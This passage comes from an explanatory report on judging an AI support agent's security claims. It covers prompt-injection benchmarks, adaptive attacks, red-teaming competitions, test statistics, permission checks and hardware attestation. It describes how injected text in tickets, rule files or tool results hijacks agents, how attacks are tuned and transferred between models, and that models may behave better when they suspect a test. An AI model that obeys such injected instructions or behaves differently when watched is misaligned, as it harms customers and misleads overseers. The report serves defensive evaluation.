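An attack success rate means little without the utility scores, since an agent that refuses every request would have a rate of zero. The rate can also be low because the agent is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed to carry them out. AgentDojo therefore also checks whether an agent can achieve the attacker's goal when a user asks for it directly.

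In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back, where the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the target's business.

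That model is long out of date, but both tests used the same agent and only the attacks changed. A vendor who reports the equivalent of the 11% isn't necessarily being dishonest, but the buyer still needs to know whether anyone wrote attacks specifically for this agent.

CAISI also warns against relying on averages. Its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five attacker goals, but those goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. For the support agent, how often attacks make it disclose another customer's order is more important than an average that includes attempts to make it write rude replies.

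### Harder benchmarks in 2026

AgentDojo's tasks favour defences that fix a plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. All 60 tasks in their benchmark, *AgentDyn*, require this, and the agent also has to follow some helpful instructions from third parties, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. AgentDyn has 28 attacker goals and 560 test cases, covering shopping, software projects and daily life.

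AgentDyn mainly tests whether an agent remains useful, and its default attack is a fixed text that recent models resist fairly well. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) combines realistic tasks with attacks that adapt. Its toolkit takes existing tests of usefulness, finds places where an outsider could plant text, and has a model rewrite each attack for up to 12 rounds. It produced 183 attacks from three such tests.

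MetaPI also distinguishes an attack from ordinary false information by what the text's author has authority to decide. A company sending a bill may set the amount, so a changed amount in its own bill does not count as an injection. A job applicant may describe their skills but may not announce that the personnel department has approved them. In the shop, a customer may claim that a parcel arrived broken, but only the shop can approve a refund.

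The table gives AgentDyn's results with GPT-4o and MetaPI's results with DeepSeek V4 Flash on customer service tasks. Usefulness is the score without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDyn: usefulness | AgentDyn: attack success | MetaPI: usefulness | MetaPI: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 96.0% | 45.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after tool results | 63.3% | 31.2% | 88.8% | 24.7% |
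| Marking untrusted text (spotlighting) | 55.0% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 20.0% |
| PIGuard, an injection classifier | 10.0% | 1.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | not tested | not tested |
| DRIFT, a plan with checks on later changes | 30.0% | 0.8% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | incompatible | incompatible |

None of these defences did well on both scores in either test. CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed no tasks, because it writes its program before the agent has seen what the task requires. DRIFT looks very secure on AgentDyn but much less so on MetaPI. The two tests differ in model, tasks and attacks, so the table can't show which of these caused the gap. A vendor who used DRIFT could quote the more flattering number.

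Neither benchmark matches the shop's agent exactly. Agents on AgentDyn often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. The scores therefore don't measure the security of an agent whose emails a person reviews. MetaPI counts an attack aimed at a tool call as successful once the agent requests the call, even if the call never takes effect. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the model obeys the attacker, but it overstates the harm if the database would have refused the request.

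MetaPI's attacks still succeeded more than 20% of the time on personal assistant tasks against newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, far above the rates in the September system cards. Neither set of figures is definitive, because the attacker in MetaPI may know the agent's design and defences, and the toolkit relies on language models to choose the attacks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of adapting an attack by keeping the tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn but revising each injection over six rounds. The only feedback used is whether earlier versions worked. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo's tasks, the success rate of attacks against PIGuard rose from 0.0% to 28.0%. Progent and DRIFT, which restrict what the agent may do, resisted attacks better, with attack success rates of 11% or less for every type of task.

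PIGuard did worst when the user let outside content determine the action, as in "do the tasks on my list". Attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time in those cases and 17.3% of the time when the user specified everything. "Answer ticket 4471" is closer to the task-list request, so a vendor's test should use tasks that leave as much open as real tickets do.

Ma and colleagues found that the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence. A vendor could therefore add an ineffective guardrail to that agent and still advertise an attack success rate near zero. Buyers should ask for the result with the guardrail switched off as well.

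### Public competitions

In a red-teaming competition, many people invent new attacks and see at once whether they work. The largest described here ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. The paper describes 44 scenarios, and all 22 models failed in every one tested. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

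The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and in close to 100% for most models with ten. A vendor can therefore make the same agent look several times safer by reporting only single-attempt results.

In the 2026 competition, 8,648 of 272,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%, but attackers succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For all the models, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas. These success rates are higher than a typical attacker could expect, because participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

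Some attacks also worked on models they weren't written for. Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, and 44% to 81% of them succeeded against each of the other models. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Someone could therefore develop an attack on another model and send the shop's support agent only one ticket, which a limit on repeated attempts would not stop.

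CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that models differed sharply in their resistance to injection, and that more capable models were not consistently more resistant. A buyer therefore cannot infer a model's resistance from its scores on other tests, and should ask for injection results for the exact model in the product.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

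Suppose a red team sends the support agent 300 hostile tickets and none succeeds. Let $p$ be the probability that a ticket succeeds, and assume for now that it is the same for every ticket and that the results are independent. The probability of 300 failures is then $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

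If no attack succeeds in a test of 300 tickets, the true attack success rate could still be about 1%. In general, $n$ trials without a successful attack give an upper bound of about $3/n$ on that rate.

One percent sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one ticket. At 1% per attempt, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63$$

To bring the upper bound on that probability down to 5%, the red team would need about 5,840 clean trials.

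The shop's vendor could point to the 50,000 tickets it processed without a change to the database. By the same calculation, the upper bound on the rate of such changes is 0.006% per ticket, but that bound covers accidents with ordinary tickets, not attacks.

### Why attackers break the calculation

Repeated attempts at the same scenario are not fully independent. Trajectory Labs' test of Anthropic's auto mode, for example, had 720 failed attempts in 72 scenarios. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. If every attempt at the same scenario would have had the same result, there were only 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4%. The right bound is probably in between, so a buyer should ask for the number of scenarios as well as the number of attempts.

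Success rates also differ between attacks. The average success rate of CAISI's five attacks rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every try had an independent 57% chance of working, each attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The smaller increase suggests that some attacks were much less likely to work than others, which an average doesn't show.

A more serious problem is that an attacker doesn't choose tickets at random. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a ticket with the text $x$ succeeds, and let $Q$ be the distribution from which the red team draws its tickets. The test estimates the average

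$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[q(x)]$$

but the attacker looks for a text with a high $q(x)$ and learns from each failure where to look next. The average can be below 1% even if one text succeeds every time, provided the red team is unlikely to try it. Adding more tickets of the same kind makes the estimate of the average more precise without making that text much easier to find. PIGuard's perfect score on the fixed attacks was accurate, and six rounds of revision were enough to make it irrelevant, much as the tuned attacks did to the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

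If fixed permissions give the agent's database role no way to write, $q(x)$ for writes through that role is zero for every ticket. The attacker learns nothing useful from a refusal. A complete list of grants and one refused attempt at each kind of change are therefore better evidence for this limit than thousands of failed attacks are for a limit in the prompt.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested. An agent may therefore behave better in an obvious test than with real customers.

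### Testing whether a permission is necessary

A limit can hold and still allow the agent more access than its work requires. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) presents a test for this that applies to the rule files coding agents read when they start work on a software project. These files normally explain how to build and test the program, but an attacker can add an instruction to read passwords or upload files.

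The tool, also called Aletheia, first has a language model turn the rule file into a list of permissions, each naming an operation and its target. An agent then does a coding task in a sandbox that grants all of these permissions. For each permission, the agent repeats the task from the same starting point with only that permission removed. The rule file stays the same, so the agent still reads the instruction but may be unable to carry it out. Ordinary software tests check the finished program after every run.

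With $n$ permissions, this takes $n+1$ runs. Let $C$ be the full configuration and $C^{-p}$ the one without permission $p$. Let $Y$ and $Y^{-p}$ be the programs the agent produces in each, and $\mathcal{A}(\cdot)$ the set of operations a configuration allows. Then

$$\text{Unnecessary}(p) \iff \text{Pass}(Y)\ \wedge\ \text{Pass}(Y^{-p})\ \wedge\ \mathcal{A}(C^{-p}) \subsetneq \mathcal{A}(C)$$

The last condition ensures that the agent lost some access. If one permission covers a single file and another covers the whole folder containing it, removing the first still leaves the agent with access to the file, so a successful run would prove nothing.

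In the paper's example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, and the rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to another computer first. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the other computer. If the agent can rename the function without the connection, Aletheia flags the rule file as suspicious.

Aletheia flagged all 314 rule files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On the harmless files, a check took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. The detection rate is limited evidence, because every test used the same small renaming task and one model, GPT-5.5. Renaming needs very little access, so almost any access an attacker adds will be unnecessary. A harmless permission may also be unnecessary for renaming a function but essential for publishing the program.

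The method can show that a permission is unnecessary for a task but not that it is necessary, because a restricted run may also fail if the agent chooses a bad plan or runs out of time. Even if the agent can do without each of several permissions individually, it may not be able to do without all of them at once. For example, an agent with two editing tools may need one of them but not both.

The shop could use the same idea if its vendor asked for a database role that can read every table. If the agent answers a representative set of tickets just as well when it can read only the orders table, the shop has good grounds to refuse access to the other tables. The shop would need to run the test several times, since one good answer could be luck.

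### What a buyer is able to test

The shop can test its own database role and firewall without asking anyone. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the shop should get written permission before attacking it, because a successful attack could expose other shops' customers and the vendor may not be able to tell the test from a real attack. A careful vendor could provide a separate account with invented customers. That account needs the same model, tools, permissions and safeguards as the live product, or the shop will be testing a different agent.

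Some test material is public. CAISI has released its extended version of AgentDojo, which adds attacks that run malicious programs, copy large amounts of data and send phishing emails. Gray Swan has published the scenarios and scoring software from the 2026 competition. It withholds most of the attacks but offers to run the full benchmark on request. Model developers received the attacks on their own models, and the British and American government institutes received all of them. A developer can therefore test its model against attacks that a buyer cannot see, but it can also train the model on them.

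The few public attacks make a very easy test. Gray Swan released 95, choosing ones that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but not on any closed model. A vendor whose agent runs on a closed model could truthfully report that the agent withstood all 95, and the buyer would learn almost nothing.

A buyer who uses a model to write new attacks may also get a misleadingly good result. In MetaPI, attacks written by GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded only 29% of the time, while those by several other models succeeded at least 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute Luna's lower rate to its refusals to write injections, which do not make the agent under attack any safer.

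If the vendor allows no hostile testing, the shop can ask for the full record of the vendor's own tests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that results for different agents are hard to compare because the tasks, assumed attackers and reporting vary. The record should therefore give the agent's exact configuration, the number of scenarios and attempts, what the attackers knew, whether they could revise their attacks, and which effects counted as a success. "No successful attacks in 300 attempts" would be reassuring if skilled people had spent weeks attacking the shop's own version of the agent, but close to meaningless if a program had sent it the same published text 300 times.

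## What can cryptographic attestation prove?

A shop that has tested the support agent on a separate account still has to trust the vendor's claim that the live agent runs the same software. Remote attestation can replace part of that trust. The computer's hardware signs a statement identifying the program that produced a result, and the shop can check this statement without access to the vendor's machine.

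The signing hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that shields a running program from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. Phones use TEEs to protect biometric logins, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". An enclave is the protected environment in which one program runs.

### The steps of remote attestation

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a vendor who runs a public program $f$. The program takes an input $x$ that the user knows and a secret input $s$, such as the vendor's prompts, and produces a response $r = f(x,s)$.

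1. As the hardware loads the program, it computes a measurement $m$. This is a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that can tie an approval to one action.
2. The program runs and computes a second hash, $d$, from the input and the response.
3. The hardware signs $m$ and $d$ with a key $k$ that never leaves it. The signed document, $\sigma$, is the attestation.
4. The user checks the signature with the platform's public key, compares $m$ with the hash of the published program, and compares $d$ with a hash of the input and response.

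In symbols, with $H$ for the hash function,

$$m = H(f), \qquad d = H(x,r), \qquad \sigma = \big(m,\ d,\ \mathrm{Sign}_k(m,d)\big)$$

If all three checks pass, the published program produced this response from this input. The user never has to see $s$.

Suppose the support agent's vendor publishes a program that looks up only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket. The shop builds the program from the published code and gets a hash that begins 5c9e. An employee types "answer ticket 4471", and the agent drafts "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday." The draft comes with an attestation in which $m$ begins 5c9e and $d$ begins a41b. The shop hashes the instruction and the draft, gets a hash that also begins a41b, and confirms the signature.

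If the vendor had removed the rule about lookups, $m$ would no longer begin 5c9e. If someone had changed "Tuesday" to "Monday" after the program finished, the shop's own hash would not match $d$. Neither hash covers the orders the database returned, so the shop still doesn't know whether the parcel will arrive on Tuesday.

The building blocks of attestation are fairly mature. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) draws on two Internet Engineering Task Force documents, one that describes the architecture of remote attestation and one that defines a standard format for the signed claims.

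### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues apply this procedure to a vendor who advertises a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. The vendor may skip the guardrail to save money, configure it badly or run a weakened version. A user who sees only the agent's replies cannot tell, and the vendor has commercial reasons not to open the whole agent to inspection.

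Proof-of-Guardrail puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program and runs the wrapper in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the vendor's private agent as the secret input $s$. The test system used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works through chat services, with GPT-5.1 as its model. The wrapper includes a local proxy that the agent has to use for every model call. The proxy applies the guardrail to the inputs, tool calls and outputs that pass through it.

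The researchers then tampered with the system in three ways.

| What they changed | Which check failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | $m$ did not match the published program | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | $d$ did not match the response | 100 of 100 |

Hashes and signatures should catch changes like these every time, so the results mainly show that the researchers built the system correctly. They did not test it against an attacker looking for a flaw in the wrapper.

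The enclave added 34% to latency on average, with individual steps slowing by 25% to 38%. A typical reply to a chat message took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Creating an attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and checking one took about 0.005 seconds. These delays hardly matter for an agent that drafts emails.

The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could run OpenClaw without an enclave. The price difference comes from the size of the machines, because a Nitro enclave has to keep the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. The larger machine costs about $140 a month instead of $8, which is unlikely to decide whether a company buys a support agent.

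In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and requests an attestation with the answer. The agent advises against it and adds a summary saying that the TEE has verified the response. Any chatbot could write that summary, so the evidence is the full signed document, which the user has to request separately and check with other software. This version also leaves $x$ out of $d$, so the attestation covers the answer but not the question.

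### A guardrail can run and still fail

Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise their proof as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, is a classifier that looks for unsafe content. On a set of real chat messages it had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54 for unsafe content, meaning that 59% of what it flagged was unsafe and that it found 54% of the unsafe cases. The F1 score combines the two:

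$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56$$

A vendor could attach a valid attestation to every reply while the guardrail missed nearly half of the unsafe content. A second guardrail, a fact checker called Loki, did better, with an F1 score of 0.76 for false statements.

A dishonest vendor can also test replies against the guardrail until harmful ones get through, because the guardrail's code must be open for users to compute $m$. In the researchers' example, a financial news agent gives misleading advice along with a truthful proof that its guardrail ran.

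The warning applies less when the guardrail is an exact rule. Suppose the attested program sends an email only if ordinary code confirms that the recipient is the ticket's author. If the code is correct and receives the right author, proof that it ran also proves that this email went to the right person. Vendors who want to make a "cannot" claim should therefore attest to such a rule and treat a classifier as an additional safeguard.

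Somebody still has to read the attested code to check that it enforces the declared limits. Neon's connector, which always set its read-only flag to false, would have passed attestation, because a hash identifies a program without showing whether it contains mistakes. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the measured image includes a Linux kernel, two programming environments and other libraries, which is far more than a buyer can review. Jin and colleagues suggest relying on guardrails that the wider community has tested, but that testing would not cover a wrapper that one vendor wrote for one product.

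### What the measurement leaves out

The hardware measures the wrapper and nothing else. In Proof-of-Guardrail, that leaves out:

- **The private agent.** The vendor can change its prompts without changing $m$. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues recommend that the vendor be allowed to add only prompts and other text that cannot run as a program.
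- **The models.** The wrapper calls GPT-5.1 over the internet. It reaches Llama Guard the same way, so the attestation covers the code that consults the classifier but not the classifier itself.
- **The tools.** A web search runs on somebody else's servers. The wrapper can confirm that it has connected to the genuine service, but not that the service's answer is true.

The support agent also depends on the shop's ticketing system, order database and mail server, all outside the enclave. A more serious gap is that an attestation covers only one run of one program, so it cannot rule out a second copy of the agent running elsewhere without the guardrail and using the same database password. Attestation therefore does not prove complete mediation, which requires that only the approved program can reach the database or the mail server.

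The shop could close this gap for email with a technique from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and includes the public key in its attestation. Anyone who has checked the attestation can then send the enclave a secret that only the measured program can decrypt. *Attestable Audits* uses this to deliver a confidential model. The shop could use it to deliver its mail server password, and no other program would have the password unless the shop gave it out or the measured program leaked it. The measured program could also require a signed approval before sending each message.

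### Private code and public logs

Vendors may refuse to publish even the wrapper. An attestation of secret code is nearly useless to a buyer, because it shows only that some program with a certain hash ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, proposes that an auditor inspect the private code and publish the findings with the code's hash. The hash reveals nothing about the code, but any later attestation with the same $m$ comes from the program the auditor inspected. The survey also describes the opposite problem, in which a vendor proves that a program is safe but not that the agent in use runs it. A buyer needs evidence of both, and must also trust the auditor's competence.

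Attestable Audits applies attestation to benchmark scores. An auditor loads a test into an enclave, the provider loads a model, and neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a document containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that its model has the same hash, and signs the reply along with the score. Hiding the test would help with injection tests, since a developer who never sees the attacks cannot train the model on them.

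Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a small Llama model on Nitro Enclaves. They tested general knowledge, summarising and toxicity, but did not test prompt injection. The enclave had no GPU and produced 1.8 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU server. Most of the extra cost came from running the model on a CPU, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU server even without an enclave. The researchers expect that GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

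The design also lets a provider audit a compressed version of a model and offer users the full one, on the argument that the compressed version is a valid approximation. This is a weak point because a buyer should want the score of the model they will use. The compressed Llama scored 51.4% on the knowledge test and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in other ways.

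The enclaves publish their results in a transparency log, a public record that can be added to but not secretly altered or erased. Without a log, a vendor could show one program to an auditor and another to a customer, each with a valid attestation. The log lets customers insist on a program whose hash is public, and it keeps a permanent record of any bad version.

Apple uses this combination in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests Apple devices can't process themselves. Apple records the servers' software in a public log, and its devices send data only to servers that attest to running software in that log. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to Apple's because outsiders can inspect the exact software in both. Apple makes the hardware and the software, so users have to trust Apple's chips to report accurately which Apple software is running.

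### Proving which model answered

In some of the September tests of Claude Fable 5.1, an older model produced most of the responses, which shows why the model's identity matters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users today cannot check whether the advertised model produced a reply. A routing service could have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker could have altered the text on the way.

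*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined ways to detect model substitution from a model's outputs and found none that works reliably against a determined provider. The provider can use a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognise the test questions and answer those with the model it advertised. The paper judged TEEs the strongest option, as long as the provider publishes measurements of its software and model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour).

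Cryptography offers another route that needs no trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights $W$, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each reply $y$ it supplies a proof that

$$y = F(W, x, z)$$

where $F$ is the model's exact computation, $x$ the prompt and $z$ the random seed used to choose words. In a zero-knowledge proof, the user learns that the equation holds and nothing else about $W$. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system of this kind, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with seven billion parameters.

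Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles a much larger open model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and hides the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, reports that a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply by default.

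Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops. For an open model with 32 billion parameters, proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. The support agent made three model calls to answer ticket 4471, so proving that many tokens for each call would add about 20 cents and nearly five minutes to each ticket. That delay would be acceptable for an emailed reply but not for a chat. Sable's proofs are 106 to 477 megabytes and are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for auditors of open models.

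Both systems prove computations by a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version instead of the original. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this mismatch by leaving the provider's normal software in place and checking random samples of the computation. Its guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass.

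Checks that use fewer computing resources have more limitations. *TOPLOC* stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens, and detected every changed model, prompt and precision in its own tests. But whoever checks the fingerprint needs the model's weights, which a closed model's customers don't have. *IMMACULATE*, by Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), audits a small share of requests and slows the service by less than 1%. It can catch a provider who regularly substitutes models, but it provides little evidence about any single reply.

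For the shop, such a proof would confirm that the model reading its tickets is the one the vendor tested. It wouldn't limit what the model does with a ticket. A genuine model can follow malicious instructions in a ticket, and the proof will still be valid. Song also explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' outputs from what is proved.

### Signed tools and recorded behaviour

A publisher can also sign a tool's definition, meaning its name, description and arguments. The agent's software checks the signature before using the tool and can refuse to use it if the definition has changed since the shop approved it. This protects against somebody altering the definition in transit, and it makes the publisher's changes visible. It does not make the description accurate. The tool that uploaded PDF files but was described as converting them locally could have had a valid signature. Signing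 also does not stop the publisher of a hosted tool from changing its code.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that Google's Agent2Agent protocol signs the information agents use to find one another, but leaves decisions about identity and permission to other systems, and that MCP does not cover identity. It also reports that the certificates companies issue to running programs prove that a trusted program is connected, but not what the program will do next.

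*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks more of the agent at once. Before each run, it compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and blocks the run if any of them differ. This would catch a vendor who quietly rewrote the support agent's instructions. So far ATI exists only in a simulation, where the checks are unsigned and run in the same process as the agent, so a vendor who controlled that process could remove them.

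Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, use "attestation" differently, to mean signed reports of what an agent does. Their system, AEGIS, is for agents on supercomputers, where many researchers share files and machines. A monitor in the operating system records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts, and signs a report every second. A central program compares each report with a profile of permitted behaviour, and can slow the agent down, suspend it or end its job. AEGIS uses no TEE and does not measure the agent's code.

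The researchers staged four kinds of attack, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them about half a second after they began. It raised no false alarms in a small sample of 42 ordinary actions. In a separate controlled test without a list of known injection patterns, it caught three of the four attacks. Its operators have to trust the operating system's kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler.

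The half-second delay matters because AEGIS acts after the event. Between 50 and 519 bytes typically left the machine before detection. That is a very small loss on a supercomputer full of large datasets, but a customer's name and address fit in about 50 bytes, so the same delay could mean a complete breach for the support agent.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

An attestation can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret and the enclave stays isolated, and researchers have broken both protections on some processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which somebody with physical access to a server extracts secrets by attaching a device to its memory. A guarded data centre makes this difficult. But if the support agent's vendor owns the server, the vendor's own staff have physical access, and the vendor is the party that the attestation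 is meant to check. The shop should therefore prefer an enclave in a large cloud provider's data centre to one in the vendor's own building.

Some attacks on attestation need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracted the root secret behind a chip's attestation key on one generation of AMD server processors. Someone with that secret could sign false attestations for the chip. A buyer who relies on attestation should therefore find out the processor generation and check it for published flaws.

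The way users connect to an enclave also has a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, showing that a user can check a genuine enclave but send encrypted data to a different, malicious machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected products include the system that processes WhatsApp messages for Meta's AI features. For the shop, the main danger would be to privacy. A reply written by the malicious machine would fail the comparison with $d$, but that machine might already have read the customer's data.

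Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit inside TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each user can choose which to trust. This makes a result harder to forge, but it also increases the risk of a leak, because one broken TEE is enough to expose the confidential material.

### Products and prototypes

The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | What it can prove | What the buyer has to trust | Status |
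|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A published guardrail ran for this response | AWS, the wrapper's code and outside model services | Prototype |
| Attestable Audits | The model that answered has a stated test score | The TEE's manufacturer and the choice of test | Prototype |
| Private Cloud Compute | The server runs software listed in a public log | Apple | Product |
| FlashProve | A committed model produced the checked token | The cryptography and the checking software | Open-source prototype |
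| Sable | A committed open model produced the whole reply | The cryptography and the checking software | Open-source research software |
| Agent2Agent signatures | Nobody has altered an agent's published details | The publisher and its signing key | Published protocol |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Model, tools and prompt match approved versions | The process that runs the agent | Simulation |
| AEGIS | Recorded behaviour stayed within a profile | The kernel, monitor and scheduler | Prototype |

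More products may follow. In August 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, announced TRACE, an open standard for runtime evidence, with AMD and Intel among its partners (OPAQUE, 2026). The source is the company's own press release, so it is evidence of interest in the idea but not of working deployments.

A vendor could already buy the hardware and use it for the support agent's second promise. The program that holds the mail password and checks for an approval can be short enough for the shop's engineer to read in an afternoon. If the vendor published the program's code and ran it in an enclave that received the password only after attestation, the shop could verify that part of the promise without seeing the vendor's prompts or trusting its model. The enclave's operating system would still be too large to read, and the shop would have to repeat the check whenever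 the vendor released a new version.

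## What do certificates, standards and contracts add, and how long does the evidence last?

Most shops have nobody who can read a vendor's code or check an attestation, so they ask for a certificate. The support agent's vendor might offer a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or an AIUC-1 certificate. Of these, only AIUC-1 requires somebody to attack the agent.

### What the certificates cover

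A SOC 2 report describes a company's general controls, such as how it gives staff access to its systems. An accounting firm writes it under the rules of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It doesn't cover prompt injection or other risks specific to agents, as Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. If the auditor checked how the vendor approves changes to live systems, the report gives the shop some evidence that no single employee can quietly give the agent a stronger database credential, but it doesn't show what the current credential allows.

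ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage AI. An accredited certification body checks these. A vendor could be certified and still sell an agent whose read-only limit exists only in the prompt, as long as the vendor had assessed that risk and documented its decision.

AIUC-1 is closer to what the shop needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. Schellman, the first auditing firm AIUC approved, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). The vendor first chooses which agents to certify. AIUC looks for gaps in their controls, helps the vendor close them, and then tests the agents with attacks that include prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. This usually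 takes four to eight weeks. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and the audit every year.

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares this to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would pay for losses caused by agents they certified. That is a reasonable answer for losses the insurance covers, but if the support agent leaked an address and the shop lost a few customers without making a claim, AIUC would lose nothing.

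The certificate's scope is a more immediate problem for the shop, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor therefore decides which agent, tools and data flows to include. A vendor could have the support agent certified without its email tool and then sell it with that tool. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test.

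The shop should also check what those tests measured. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists quarterly outside evaluations for angry replies, offensive content and answers beyond the agent's subject. An agent could do well on all of these even if nobody had tried to make it change an order. The results for unauthorised tool calls are much more relevant to a read-only promise.

### Guidance that nobody certifies

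OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes a list of ten major risks for agentic applications. AIUC-1 maps its controls to this list, but OWASP does not certify products. If a vendor calls its agent "aligned with OWASP", the vendor or a consultant has compared the agent with the list, possibly without running any attack. The list is more useful to the shop as a source of questions or a plan for a red team.

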